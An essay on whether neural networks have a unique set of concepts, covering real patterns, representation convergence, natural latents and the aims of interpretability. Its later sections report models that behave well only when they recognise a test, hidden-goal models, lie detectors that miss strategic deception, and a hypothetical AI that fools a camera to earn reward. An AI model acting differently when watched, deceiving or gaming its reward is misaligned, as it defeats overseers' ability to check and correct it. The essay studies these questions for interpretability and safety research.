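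McAllister starts from the fact that any list of numbers E can be written as any other list A of the same length plus a remainder, E − A, so we can always call A the pattern and the remainder noise. Scientists divide the same data in several such ways. Oceanographers who measure the height of the sea's surface find a bulge at the equator caused by the Earth's rotation, broad hills and valleys caused by uneven gravity, and smaller patterns caused by tides, currents and wind. Someone studying one of these patterns treats the others as noise. McAllister argues that neither prediction nor compression separates real patterns from bogus ones, and concludes that if any pattern is real, they all are. This view would affect the search for a network's ontology in much the same way as instrumentalism, though it is a different position, because a decomposition's being real would no longer be a reason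 to prefer it to another.

He is right that compression depends on the noise as well as on the pattern. The same cause could produce the best compression in one experiment and poor compression in another, where other causes interfere more. The sensor example has a similar weakness, because the winning rule changes with the number of readings.

His positive argument is weaker. He holds that causes in the world produce the whole dataset, so some subset of those causes must produce each component. But suppose component A is a list of phone numbers. The heights of the sea equal the phone numbers plus a remainder, which contains the same phone numbers with a minus sign, so they cancel. No change to the tides or the wind would remove the phone numbers from one part without changing the other.

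After splitting a layer's activations into signal and noise, interpretability researchers can delete the supposed noise and check whether the network still behaves the same, a test oceanographers can't run. A split that fails is wrong about the network, whatever the analyst's aims were, though several splits may pass.

### Patterns in the data, patterns in the network

Recent papers that apply Dennett's ideas to machine learning mostly concern patterns in a network's training data. Whether the network's own states contain those patterns, divided up in the same way, is a separate question.

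Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, requires a real pattern both to compress the data and to support predictions clearly better than chance. In one of his examples, a network of about 700 adjustable numbers learned the shape of a landscape from 262,144 points, generated by a formula with a central peak, a crater and some ripples. The network compressed the points enormously, so it found a real pattern by Dennett's standard, but it did so by joining many flat pieces at their edges. It can do this without a variable for the peak or the crater. Freeborn suspects that this is typical, and that networks often succeed through locally reliable fragments that do not match the natural variables of what they model.

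Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, describe training as a search for real patterns. They trained a network to recognise cancer in images of tissue from one Dutch hospital. It gave a cancerous image a higher cancer score than a healthy one 98% of the time on new images from the same hospital, and 94% of the time on images from another hospital that stained its samples differently. They infer that the network had learned some patterns specific to the first hospital and some that both hospitals share.

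These patterns belong to the images. Pizzochero and Ratti use the network's internal states to study them, and measure how familiar a new image is by its distance from the nearest training images in a space of 512 internal numbers. Images the network got wrong were typically almost twice as far away as those it got right. These distances are useful for predicting errors, but they don't show whether the network has one variable for staining and another for cancer, because they would be the same if every direction mixed the two. Pizzochero and Ratti take no position on realism.

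The same gap appears in work on language. Ladyman and Nefdt (2026), in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, argue that language models can capture the "modal structure" of a language, roughly what is and isn't possible in it, without revealing all its mechanisms. In a commentary, they asked whether linguistic patterns are in the language or in the head. The reply, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, points out that real patterns need not come from simple mechanisms. Patterns in the Game of Life do, but beliefs and desires, which Dennett also counts as real patterns, depend on something very complicated. This leaves open which concepts a given model uses.

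One can apply Dennett's test to a network's activations. Suppose a layer has 500 neurons and each activation is recorded to 8 bits, so that one vector takes 4,000 bits. A sparse dictionary with 16,384 entries can describe the vector using 20 of them, with 14 bits to identify each entry and 8 bits for its strength, or 440 bits in total. Storing the dictionary adds about 66 bits per vector if a million vectors share it. The errors must also be recorded, but they are smaller than the activations and need fewer bits. If the entries account for half the variance, recording the errors instead of the activations saves roughly half a bit per neuron, or 250 bits, which is less than the 506 bits needed for the entries and the dictionary. If they account for fifteen sixteenths, it saves about 2 bits per neuron, or 1,000 bits, which is more than the 506 bits needed.

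The second dictionary is therefore a real pattern in the activations, but the first is not, however readable its entries are. This test is more demanding than asking people to label the entries, but it doesn't resolve feature splitting, because a smaller and a larger dictionary could both pass. It also gives credit for recording activations that the rest of the network may ignore.

### The network as its own observer

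A realist can accept Dennett's claim that patterns are relative to observers and still hold that a network has its own division into concepts. Dennett's patterns are relative because observers differ in what they can detect and what they care about. But within a network, only the later layers use a layer's activations, and their weights fix which differences they respond to. If those weights favour one division of the activations, that division is the network's own, and an outside observer who prefers another is not describing the network's concepts.

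This reply doesn't assume that the later layers have interests. A neuron that receives two activations with weights 2 and 1 gets an input of 2 whether the activations are (1, 0) or (0, 2). It responds identically to both, so the difference doesn't exist for that neuron, and we can establish this by arithmetic without interpreting anything.

It is harder to say what the neuron's input stands for. Williams and colleagues initially define a feature as a correspondence between part of a model's internals and some external condition, which the model uses to carry out a task. The requirement that the model use the correspondence matters because activations correspond to many conditions that play no part in the model's success.

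Philosophers have developed this idea for animals. In 1959, researchers found nerve fibres in the frog's eye that respond to small, dark, moving objects. Frogs snap at such objects, which are usually insects. The fibres' activity corresponds to "insect", "food" and "small dark moving thing", so it could represent any of these. Ruth Millikan argues that it represents food, because the systems that use the signal help the frog to survive only when the signal coincides with food. Nicholas Shea, in his 2018 book *Representation in Cognitive Science*, asks which correspondence explains how the system achieves the outcomes that evolution or learning has stabilised. For a neural network, training would supply those outcomes.

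Shea's approach can rule out many contents. Suppose a direction in a dog classifier is active for dogs and for fluffy toys, and the training set had many fluffy toys labelled "not a dog". If later layers combine this direction with another one for toys, a correspondence with fluffiness explains how the network classifies both dogs and toys correctly, while a correspondence with dogs alone does not. But if every fluffy thing in training was a dog, both correspondences explain the network's success equally well. The training history then doesn't determine which one a researcher should choose, so the network's use of a direction may pick out a definite direction without determining what it represents.

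### Words that a model is ready to say

The best recent evidence about how a network uses its own activations comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an Anthropic report (Gurnee et al., July 2026). Gurnee and colleagues looked for the parts of a language model's activations that the model can put into words. Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

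The Jacobian lens assigns a direction to every token (a word or piece of a word) in the model's vocabulary, at every layer. Roughly, it calculates how a tiny change to an activation would change each token's score, at that point in the text and later, and averages this over a thousand texts. A token's direction is the one that raises its score most on average, whether or not the model is about to produce that token.

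Gurnee and colleagues point out that the same activation can be written as a sum of these directions in many ways, because there are more tokens than dimensions. They therefore consider only sums of a few directions, usually no more than 25, and call that limit somewhat arbitrary. Such sums capture at most 10% of an activation's variance.

That small part has a large effect on what the model reports. In one test, researchers asked the model to think of something from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they tried to replace its choice with another, for example soccer with rugby. To do this, they split the model's usual representation of each concept into a part inside this small space, which held only 6–7% of the variance on average, and a remainder. Swapping the first part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping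 the remainder, scaled to the same size, did so in only 5%.

This result follows partly from how Gurnee and colleagues chose the directions, which was for their effect on words. They also found that, in the middle layers, the next block of neurons amplifies these directions about ten times as much as random ones. That too follows partly from the choice, because a direction that strongly affects the final output has to get through the layers in between.

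Their experiment on attention heads is harder to explain this way. In another test, they had planted a concept in the model's activations and asked whether it noticed anything, and it named the concept in 54% of trials. That fell to 9% when they disabled the 1% of heads in these layers that copy the directions most strongly and faithfully from one place in the text to another. Disabling random heads caused no drop. Disabling the copying heads changed the model's most likely next word at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads. So particular parts of the network seem to use this small space for particular purposes, and cutting off their access to it seems to do little damage to the rest.

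This is encouraging for the realist, because the experiments favour one region of the activations over others of the same size, based on weights and interventions rather than an analyst's taste.

These results do not single out one list of concepts, however. The lens has one direction per token, so a concept that takes two tokens to write has no direction of its own. This limit comes from the vocabulary that engineers gave the model. Gurnee and colleagues also found that, in some layers, the sparse-autoencoder entries closest to this space were amplified more than the token directions, which they take as a sign that the lens captures the underlying directions only approximately.

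Their experiments also suggest that different computations within one network can categorize things differently. In one experiment, the model read a passage that had to continue with an adjective. When asked for the next word, it gave an adjective, but the lens did not show "adjective" anywhere in the passage. When asked what part of speech would come next, it answered correctly and the lens did show "adjective". The model used the grammatical fact both times, in one form to choose a word and in another to name the category. A single layer might therefore supply "adjective" as a concept to one computation and only a tendency towards certain words to another.

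### What would count against the reply

If later layers responded about equally to every direction, their use of the activations would not favour any one way of dividing them into concepts. This could happen, because a layer's activations feed many thousands of neurons and attention heads, which can far outnumber the layer's dimensions, so that every direction affects at least one of them. The reply holds only if later components read clustered directions, so that many of them depend on the same few quantities. Gurnee and colleagues' results suggest some clustering in one small part of the activations, but whether it extends to the other 90% or so is unknown.

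Stable disagreement between users would also count against a single division. Users that differ only in how coarse or fine their concepts are could still share one hierarchy. But suppose one group of heads divides animals by species and age, another divides them by species and weight, and each depends on its own division across many tasks. One list of all the variables would still describe the layer correctly, but each group would have its own division, and the network would not favour a single one.

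A more direct test would compare two decompositions of the same layer that disagree about its concepts. Researchers would use each, at the same description length, to predict how the later layers respond to new interventions. If one consistently predicted better, including on inputs and interventions that neither was fitted to, the way the network uses the layer would favour that decomposition. If they predicted equally well however many interventions the researchers tried, they would be like Jones's and Brown's patterns, except that the researchers would have looked inside the network. Zhang and Wang's experiment on the entries for "the" and for possessives is a small version of this test, and the later layers' responses did not follow the dictionary's distinction.

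Even a clear winner would depend on what counts as a response. Two directions that lead to the same word will look the same to someone who records only the final output, but different to someone who records every later activation. If the realist replies that every later activation matters because each is part of the network, then tiny differences that never affect any output also count, and a description of the network's own division may be nearly as long as a full list of its activations. Ignoring those differences shortens the description but requires choosing how much error to accept, which is the choice that divided Jones and Brown.

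## Does the world itself fix which concepts a network learns?

Even if a network's later layers favour one way of dividing up its activations, that division could be an accident of one training run. Many researchers doubt that it is, because they think the structure of the world pushes capable learners towards the same concepts. Trunks, leaves and roots usually occur together, for example, so a system with the concept "tree" can predict many things at once that a system without it would have to learn separately.

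### Three hypotheses about convergence

In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues proposed the universality hypothesis, that different networks form similar features and circuits. They had found detectors for edges and curves in several image classifiers, though they called their evidence anecdotal. Edges are also the easiest case, because one can show mathematically that edge detectors encode small patches of a photograph efficiently, and nobody has a similar derivation for a concept like "dog".

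According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth developed, a few summary variables capture most of the information that one part of the world contains about distant parts, and everyday human concepts correspond to such variables. If so, many kinds of mind should arrive at the same concepts.

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from images and another from text. This hypothesis is the easiest of the three to test, and most of the recent measurements concern it.

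### Pictures and captions

Researchers can compare an image model with a language model by giving the image model a set of pictures and the language model their captions. Each picture becomes a point in the image model's activation space, and each caption becomes a point in the language model's. For each picture, the researchers list the ten nearest pictures and the ten captions nearest to its own caption, then count how many of the listed pictures have their captions on the second list. The neighbour score is the average share of matches over all the pictures. Using 1,024 picture-caption pairs, Huh and colleagues found that the score was higher for more capable language models.

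The score has a reliable chance baseline. If the captions were shuffled, two lists of ten would share about 1% of their items (10/1,023), whatever the models' size. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) pointed out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that other scores lack this property. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs at once, and its value for unrelated data grows with the number of dimensions, so larger models would look more alike even if they had nothing in common. Researchers also usually report the best match over all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs, which makes a high score by chance more likely.

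Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions many times, repeating the whole procedure each time, including the search for the best layers, and measuring how far the real score exceeded the shuffled ones. Over 204 pairs of models, the correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They conclude that as models become more capable, their representations become more similar in which inputs are neighbours but not in how far apart inputs are. They present this as a refinement of Huh and colleagues' hypothesis, not a refutation.

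*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) disputes the negative half of this result, arguing that the correction can erase a real trend. Chance levels for CKA differ between layers, and the layer with the highest chance level may not be the one with the best real match. If chance levels rise faster than real matches as models grow, the corrected score falls. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correction changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. The trend kept its sign when Shi and colleagues compared layers fixed in advance, so they regard convergence in overall geometry as an open question.

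Koepke and colleagues reported in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) that the neighbour score falls sharply on much larger sets of pictures. Among 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest are the closest 1%, but among a million they are the closest 0.001%. Two models that group beaches together may still disagree about which ten are most like a given beach. Shi and colleagues found that the score stayed nearly stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the set, so at least part of the fall comes from comparing a smaller fraction of the set. The agreement researchers have found so far is therefore fairly coarse.

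*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that agreement is more than local because minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the points, also converge. But a minimum spanning tree always links each point to its nearest neighbour. In the models that Shi and colleagues studied, these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links the trees shared, so this measure mostly repeats the neighbour score.

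### What a shared arrangement leaves open

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the models converge to. This is partly because models can arrange inputs in similar ways for several reasons.

The training procedure is one cause of convergence between networks. Ziyin and Chuang studied deep linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse completely with mathematics. When stochastic gradient descent trains two such networks of different sizes on different data, they learn the same representation, up to a rotation. Most solutions with equally low loss do not match in this way, so the convergence here comes from the training method. By contrast, Shi and colleagues show that two linear autoencoders with different starting weights can learn different distances between the same inputs, however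 much data they receive, unless training also penalises large weights.

The training objective can also affect what a network learns. In another simplified model, Shi and colleagues prove that networks trained on two different objectives can order the distances between inputs the same way but differ in the distances themselves. Each input keeps its neighbours, but the proportions change. For example, squared distances of 1 and 2 in one network could become about 1.26 and 1.73 in the other. Several of these theorems' predictions failed in networks that did not meet their assumptions, so the theorems show what can happen but not what usually does.

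Two models could also converge because both learned from human choices, even if a different sample of the same world would have led them to other concepts. Photographs show what people thought worth photographing, and captions describe it in human categories. Training on data that people did not select would help to separate the influence of these choices from that of the world itself, though people still design the instruments that collect the data.

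Under the strongest version of convergence, all capable models would place their inputs at exactly the same distances from one another. Any two models' arrangements would then be identical except for a rotation, shift or reflection, but this would not determine which directions are the concepts. Two models could place the four pets described earlier at the corners of the same square and still divide them into concepts differently.

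The arrangement of the points doesn't settle what they represent either. An image model might group beaches together because of the colour of sand, while a language model might do so because of the word "beach". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that without a criterion for what a representation is about, proponents of the Platonic hypothesis risk mistaking a correlation for a shared representation.

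### Two agents with the same predictions

A theorem about the variables themselves could give a better reason to expect convergence. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) start from a problem the philosopher W. V. Quine made famous, that two theories can make identical predictions but posit completely different things. They ask when a concept in one theory must still have a counterpart in the other.

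They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. The agents give the same probability to every combination of observations, but each explains the observations with a hidden variable of their own, called a latent. Alice's variable is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once the variable's value is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
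- Redundancy: one can work out the variable's value from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

Suppose X₁ and X₂ are the left and right shoes of a pair. They always match in colour, and nothing else about one shoe helps to predict the other. Colour is then a natural latent, because it accounts for the whole connection between the shoes and can be determined from either one.

The theorem states that if Bob's variable also mediates between X₁ and X₂, then Alice's natural latent is a function of it. Bob's variable cannot be brand alone if the brand sells both red and black pairs, because even if he knows the brand, he can infer from a red left shoe that the right one is red. His variable could be "brand and colour", or something Alice has no word for, but its value must determine the colour.

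The proof in the exact case takes a few lines. First suppose that X₁ and X₂ are independent and that some quantity Q can be computed from either, so that Q = f(X₁) = g(X₂). For any value q,

P(Q = q) = P(f(X₁) = q and g(X₂) = q) = P(f(X₁) = q) · P(g(X₂) = q) = P(Q = q)².

If a quantity Q can be computed from either of two independent parts, the probability that Q falls in any given set equals its own square. That probability must be 0 or 1, so Q has one value with certainty.

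Let Q be Alice's natural latent. Because Bob's variable mediates between X₁ and X₂, they are independent once its value is fixed. Q can be computed from either X₁ or X₂, and this holds in Bob's model too because he agrees with Alice about every probability. So Q is constant for each value of Bob's variable, which means that Bob's variable determines Q.

Conversely, if every mediating variable Bob could have determines Alice's mediating variable, hers must be a natural latent. Bob could use X₁ itself as his variable, because once X₁ is known, X₂ adds no information about it. Alice's variable must therefore be computable from X₁ alone, and by the same argument from X₂ alone. If Alice and Bob both have natural latents, each latent determines the other, so the two are the same up to translation.

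### Two batches of a thousand rolls

Real cases are seldom exact. The post *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* gives the example of a die of unknown bias rolled 2,000 times. X₁ is the first 1,000 rolls, X₂ is the last 1,000, and the latent is the bias.

Suppose the die shows six 30% of the time. Someone who knows this learns nothing about the second batch by counting the sixes in the first, so mediation is exact. The bias can also be estimated from either batch alone. A batch of 1,000 rolls has 300 sixes on average, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 14.5, so the estimate is typically within about 1.5 percentage points of the truth. If each observation were a single roll, it would reveal almost nothing about the bias, so whether the bias is a natural latent depends on how the rolls are divided into observations.

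*Why Care About Natural Latents?* supposes that Alice models the rolls with a biased die, while Bob uses a large neural network that makes the same predictions. If an interpretability researcher finds activations in Bob's network that mediate between two batches of rolls, those activations must encode the bias, possibly with much else. If the activations can instead be estimated from either batch alone, the bias must determine them, but they might record only how often the die shows a one or a two. Activations that meet both conditions carry the same information as the bias.

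Wentworth and Lorell measure departures from the exact conditions in bits. In their example, a coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and the coin is flipped in two batches of 1,000. The quantity of interest is whether most flips in a batch are heads. Given the second batch, the remaining uncertainty about the answer for the first is 0.058 bits on average, compared with 1 bit for a yes/no question with equally likely answers. Most of this uncertainty comes from the 6% of possible coins whose chance of heads is within about 0.03 of one half.

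In the approximate theorem, the error is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. The coin's bias mediates exactly and the redundancy error is 0.058 bits, so the bias determines the majority to within 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits. The same limit would apply to any other variable that mediated exactly.

### A proof that failed

The majority of heads is easy to recover from either batch, but no batch is enough to determine the bias exactly, because it is a number with unlimited decimal places. If Alice rounds the die's chance of a six to the nearest tenth, both batches will usually give the same answer, unless the true value is near a boundary such as 0.25. But the rounded value mediates less well than the exact one. Among dice that round to 30%, one that shows 340 sixes in the first batch will probably show more than 300 in the second. Finer rounding improves mediation but weakens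 redundancy.

Wentworth and Lorell's earlier work used a looser definition, which they call stochastic, that avoids some of this trouble. It requires only that someone who has seen one batch learns almost nothing more about the variable from the other. The theorem above uses the stricter, deterministic definition, which requires that someone can work out the variable's value from one batch. In an August 2025 post, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, they claimed to prove that whenever a stochastic latent exists, a deterministic one exists with comparable errors. They therefore wrote *Natural Latents* believing that the stricter definition lost no generality.

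Other researchers constructed counterexamples to one step of the proof, and Wentworth and Lorell then added a note saying that the proof had a fatal flaw and the problem was still open. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* reports that the error in that step has no upper limit in some cases, but that numerical evidence still favoured the proof's conclusion.

In August 2026, Lorell published a new proof, constructed with help from language models and checked in Lean, a program for verifying proofs. For two observations that each have finitely many possible values, it guarantees a strict latent whose total error is at most 1,771 times that of the loose one. If the loose error is 0.01 bits, the strict error could be as high as 17.7 bits, so the guarantee is useless for a question whose answer holds 1 bit. Others soon reduced the factor to 96, and numerical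 searches suggest that the true value is around 2. The gap in generality now seems to be closed in principle, but the guarantee will be of little practical use until the proven factor is much smaller.

### What the theorem does not cover

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of what they observe. A person and a language model agree only roughly. The theorem tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy but not, in general, small disagreements about predictions. However, the agents need to agree only about X₁ and X₂.

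It also doesn't establish how common natural latents are. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are single bits that match 90% of the time, with 0 and 1 equally common. All four combinations can occur, so the only variable that can be computed with certainty from each bit alone is a constant, which doesn't explain why the bits usually match. Approximate solutions are poor too. Using X₁ as the latent gives perfect mediation, but someone who sees only X₂ has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it. Using a constant gives perfect redundancy, but leaves 0.53 bits of shared information unexplained. Many relations are about this noisy, such as the one between a parent's height and a child's. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* predicts that concepts such as "car" and "tree" will need more complicated structures that combine several natural latents.

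The most serious limit for interpretability is that a network's activations need not contain the latent in any convenient form. Some networks read a sequence one item at a time and keep only a fixed-size internal state. Such a network can use the first 1,000 rolls to predict the next 1,000 only through that state, so the whole state mediates between the two batches. If the network predicts as well as Alice does, its state must approximately determine whatever both batches reveal about the die. But a transformer can access every earlier roll. Its mediator could be the whole set of its activations for the first batch, which might amount to little more than a copy of the rolls.

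The theorem still holds for that copy, since the rolls determine an estimate of the bias. But the theorem allows any function from the copy to the estimate, so the function may compute that estimate even if the network has not, as an unrestricted alignment map can.

Even when two agents both have natural latents, the latents can take different forms, though each can be translated into the other. For example, one network could store a probability of 0.2, another the equivalent odds of 0.25, and a third a scrambled code for the same probability.

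Wentworth and Lorell give reasons to expect actual learners to use natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, meaning that every other mediator determines it, so a system with little room to pass information from one part to another has a reason to keep it and drop the rest. It is also the largest variable that each part reveals by itself, which makes it useful to a system that must cope with missing or corrupted inputs. They offer these reasons as intuitions, not theorems, and the measurements of neighbour scores do not test them directly.

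### Does physics depend on the describer?

Wentworth and Lorell's standard physical example is a gas that has settled to a steady temperature. Separate portions of the gas all give the same temperature, and once it is known, the molecules in one portion give almost no information about those in another. Temperature is a strong candidate for a concept that belongs to the world rather than to an observer.

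Critics reply that the physics behind this example already depends on an observer's choices. Ludwig Boltzmann defined entropy by counting the microscopic arrangements compatible with a gas's visible state. Positions and speeds vary continuously, so this count is infinite unless someone first divides the possibilities into cells, and classical mechanics does not determine how large the cells should be. If physicists skip this division, called coarse-graining, and calculate entropy from the exact probabilities, the entropy of an isolated gas never rises. Its increase, the main fact that entropy should explain, appears only in the coarser description.

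Physicists' concepts also change with scale. Newton treated gravity as a force and mass as additive, whereas in relativity gravity is the curvature of spacetime and a system's mass can differ from the sum of its parts' masses. Ray theory predicts infinite brightness where rays of light bunch together, as in the bright curve at the bottom of a cup, while wave theory predicts a finite brightness with fine fringes. The philosopher Robert Batterman argues that explaining these fringes takes concepts from both theories. If physics needs a mix of concepts like this, there may be no single list that all good learners would converge on.

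The realist can accept that someone must choose a scale but deny that this choice determines what they will find at that scale. A cube of air a hundredth of a millimetre wide contains about 25 billion molecules, and their average energy gives the temperature to within about five parts in a million. An estimate from ten molecules would typically be off by about 26%. Anyone who divides the gas into portions larger than this cube will therefore find the same temperature, whether the portions are the size of a pinhead or a bucket. Similarly, if Boltzmann's cells are small enough, changing their size adds a constant to the entropy, which cancels out when physicists compare two states of the same gas.

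This reply works less well for entropy growth, which does depend on the level of description. But a quantity can depend on that level without being arbitrary, because a physicist who has chosen the level can still be wrong about how entropy changes.

A change of theory need not discard the old concepts either. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that where an old theory predicted two parts of the world correctly, any new theory that fully explains the connection between them must determine the old theory's natural latents. Newton's theory predicts the motions of most planets so well that Einstein's variables should determine something very close to Newton's masses. But Newton's predictions for Mercury are slightly wrong, and the theorem does not cover small disagreements in general, so for real theories this is plausible but not proven.

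The training data and the task determine what a network has to predict and at what level of detail, so much of what critics attribute to the observer's choice is fixed before any researcher looks inside the network. Given both, there is a fact about whether a natural latent connects two parts of the data. That fact can differ between networks, since one trained on photographs and one trained on simulations of molecules could each learn definite concepts but share few of them.

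## Which aims of interpretability need a unique ontology?

Even if the world pushes networks towards certain concepts, researchers may still find several incompatible decompositions of one network that pass all their tests. How much of a problem this is depends on their aim, which may be to predict the network's behaviour, change it, detect a particular danger, show that no danger remains, or state human goals using the network's own concepts.

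### Predicting behaviour

Suppose a bank uses a network to approve loans, and two researchers explain it differently. One says the network computes how much money applicants have left each month after debt payments and approves those with more than $1,000. The other says it computes the share of income that goes to debt payments and approves those below one half. If every applicant in their tests earns $2,000 a month, the two explanations always agree, and swapping internal states between applicants will not distinguish them. But for someone who earns $10,000 a month and pays $6,000 towards debts, the first explanation predicts approval and the second predicts refusal.

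A bank that trusted the wrong explanation of its network would make bad predictions about the network's output for high earners. But anyone can easily find the mistake by running the network on those applicants. Having two explanations helps, because comparing them shows which applicants to test.

Such a mistake is harder to find when nobody can run the case in question. For example, developers may want to know how a model will behave after further training. Two accounts that fit the present model equally well can predict different behavior, and the developers would have to train a copy to find out what happens.

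### Steering and editing

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations while the model runs. They can make one by running the model on pairs of texts that differ in some behaviour, such as whether the reply gives in to a user's pressure, and averaging the differences between the activations.

Anthropic used steering when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, the rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for test awareness, the rate rose to about 8%.

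Any direction that stops the model from recognising tests would do if that were the only aim. But the researchers also wanted to estimate how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test, and the 8% is a good estimate only if the direction represents little besides test recognition. Another decomposition might describe the same direction as a mixture of "this is a test" and "be careful here". If that were right, subtracting the direction would also make the model less careful, and this would account for some of the 8%. To rule this out, the researchers would need to know what this one direction represents, but not the model's whole ontology.

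Removing a behaviour is more demanding than producing one. A researcher needs only one working direction or circuit to produce a behaviour. But if two circuits each suffice for a dangerous behaviour, a researcher who finds and deletes one may report success while the other still works.

### A swap that works through an unused path

In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda argued that an intervention can succeed and still mislead researchers about where a network keeps its information. A network with three hidden neurons illustrates their argument. For an input x, the neurons' values are x, 0 and x, and the output is twice the second value plus the third. The output therefore always equals x, and only the third neuron contributes to it. The first neuron has no effect on the output, and the second could affect it but is always 0.

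In a run with x = 1, the average of the first two neurons is 0.5. Replacing it with the average from a run with x = 3, which is 1.5, adds 1 to each of the two neurons.

| run | first neuron | second neuron | third neuron | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x = 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| x = 1 after the swap | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The swap changes the output exactly as it would if the first two neurons carried x. But it works by switching on the second neuron, which ordinary inputs never do. Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion and reported cases in language models, including one in GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification task.

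They also used it to explain a puzzle about editing facts. Researchers had tried to find the layer that stores a fact, for example by scrambling a prompt and checking which layer's original activations restore the right answer. But a 2023 study by Peter Hase and colleagues found that this barely predicted which layer was best to edit. If an edit can work through a path the model does not normally use, its success is weak evidence of where the model stored the fact.

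Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that this definition of an illusion also rules out explanations people would find natural and want to keep. They attributed the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov's team had trained and evaluated its interventions.

A small change to the example shows how a natural explanation could count as an illusion. Suppose the three neurons have the values x, −x and x, and the output is their sum. A natural explanation is that the first neuron holds x and passes it to the output, and swapping that neuron alone does change the output correctly. However, half the difference between the first two neurons is always x, and half their sum is always 0. Replacing the first two neurons with these two quantities gives the earlier network, and swapping the first neuron is then the swap in the table.

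The two sides differed partly over what an explanation was for. Makelov and colleagues wanted to know which parts carry information when the network runs normally. Geiger had helped to develop distributed alignment search, which judges a direction by the effects of swapping it. Someone who only wants to control the output can use the swap in either network, but someone who wants to stop the network from using x can't do so by deleting the first two neurons, because that leaves the output unchanged in both.

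### Catching one hazard

Suppose researchers want to detect lying and find two directions that separate honest answers from lies in their examples. One tracks whether the model's statement is false, and the other tracks whether the model is reasoning about how to mislead someone. The two directions agree on every example because all the lies were false statements. But a model can also mislead people with carefully chosen truths, and a detector based on the first direction would miss this kind of deception.

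The researchers can use both detectors and examine any case that either one flags. This produces some false alarms, but the researchers don't have to decide which direction belongs to the model's real ontology. The approach works only if at least one detector catches the lies that the model will actually tell. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* warns that a detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a written plan to lie, could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

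Researchers who don't know which hazard to look for need a method that suggests possibilities. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal, and teams who did not know the goal tried to discover it with different techniques. The experimenters could check a team's guess against the real goal, however the team arrived at it. So two incompatible decompositions would have served equally well if both had led a team to the goal.

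### Certifying that nothing has been missed

A useful decomposition may not be enough to certify that a model is free of some danger. Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical analysis that covers 30% of a model's computations and finds no circuit for deception. Such a circuit could be in the other 70%. They advise researchers to report only what they examined, for example that they found no deception circuit among the parts with the top 10% of importance scores.

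A complete decomposition would fix the coverage problem, but searching its list of features for bad ones could still miss harmful behavior. Suppose one complete decomposition has a feature for "deceive the user", while another splits the same activations into "what the user believes", "what is true" and "say something different", each of which has harmless uses. An inspector with the second list might find nothing to worry about, and uniqueness would not help if that list were the only correct one. The inspector has to check what the features do in combination, which is much more work.

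Certification by proof does not need a unique ontology either. Several groups have studied small networks trained on group operations, such as finding the result of reordering five objects twice. As Barez and colleagues recount, one team explained the networks with representation theory, which describes group elements as matrices, and a later team called this incomplete and proposed an explanation based on cosets, which are subsets of the group. Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues then found that both explanations were incomplete and offered a broader one. They used it to prove at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained on the five-object task, whereas the earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee. If someone proved the same bound using a different explanation, both proofs would be valid.

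These proofs cover accuracy on a small, exactly defined task. Nobody has a comparable definition of "deceptive" for a language model, and few researchers expect to fully explain a large model soon. According to Robert Wiblin's introduction to a 2025 interview with Nanda, Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability is probably dead.

### Stating human goals in a network's terms

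Some alignment researchers hope to find a model's ontology so that they can state human concepts and values in it, which they call ontology identification. In a standard example, from a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault that its owners watch through a camera. The owners want to train the system to keep the diamond safe, not just to keep the camera image looking right.

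Suppose researchers find an internal variable that one decomposition labels "the diamond is in the vault" and another labels "the camera shows a diamond". Both labels fit equally well as long as nobody tampers with the camera. If a thief takes the diamond and tapes a photograph of it over the lens, the variable should turn off if the first label is right and stay on if the second is. If the second label is right and the researchers reward the system for keeping the variable on, the system could earn its reward by taping up the photograph itself.

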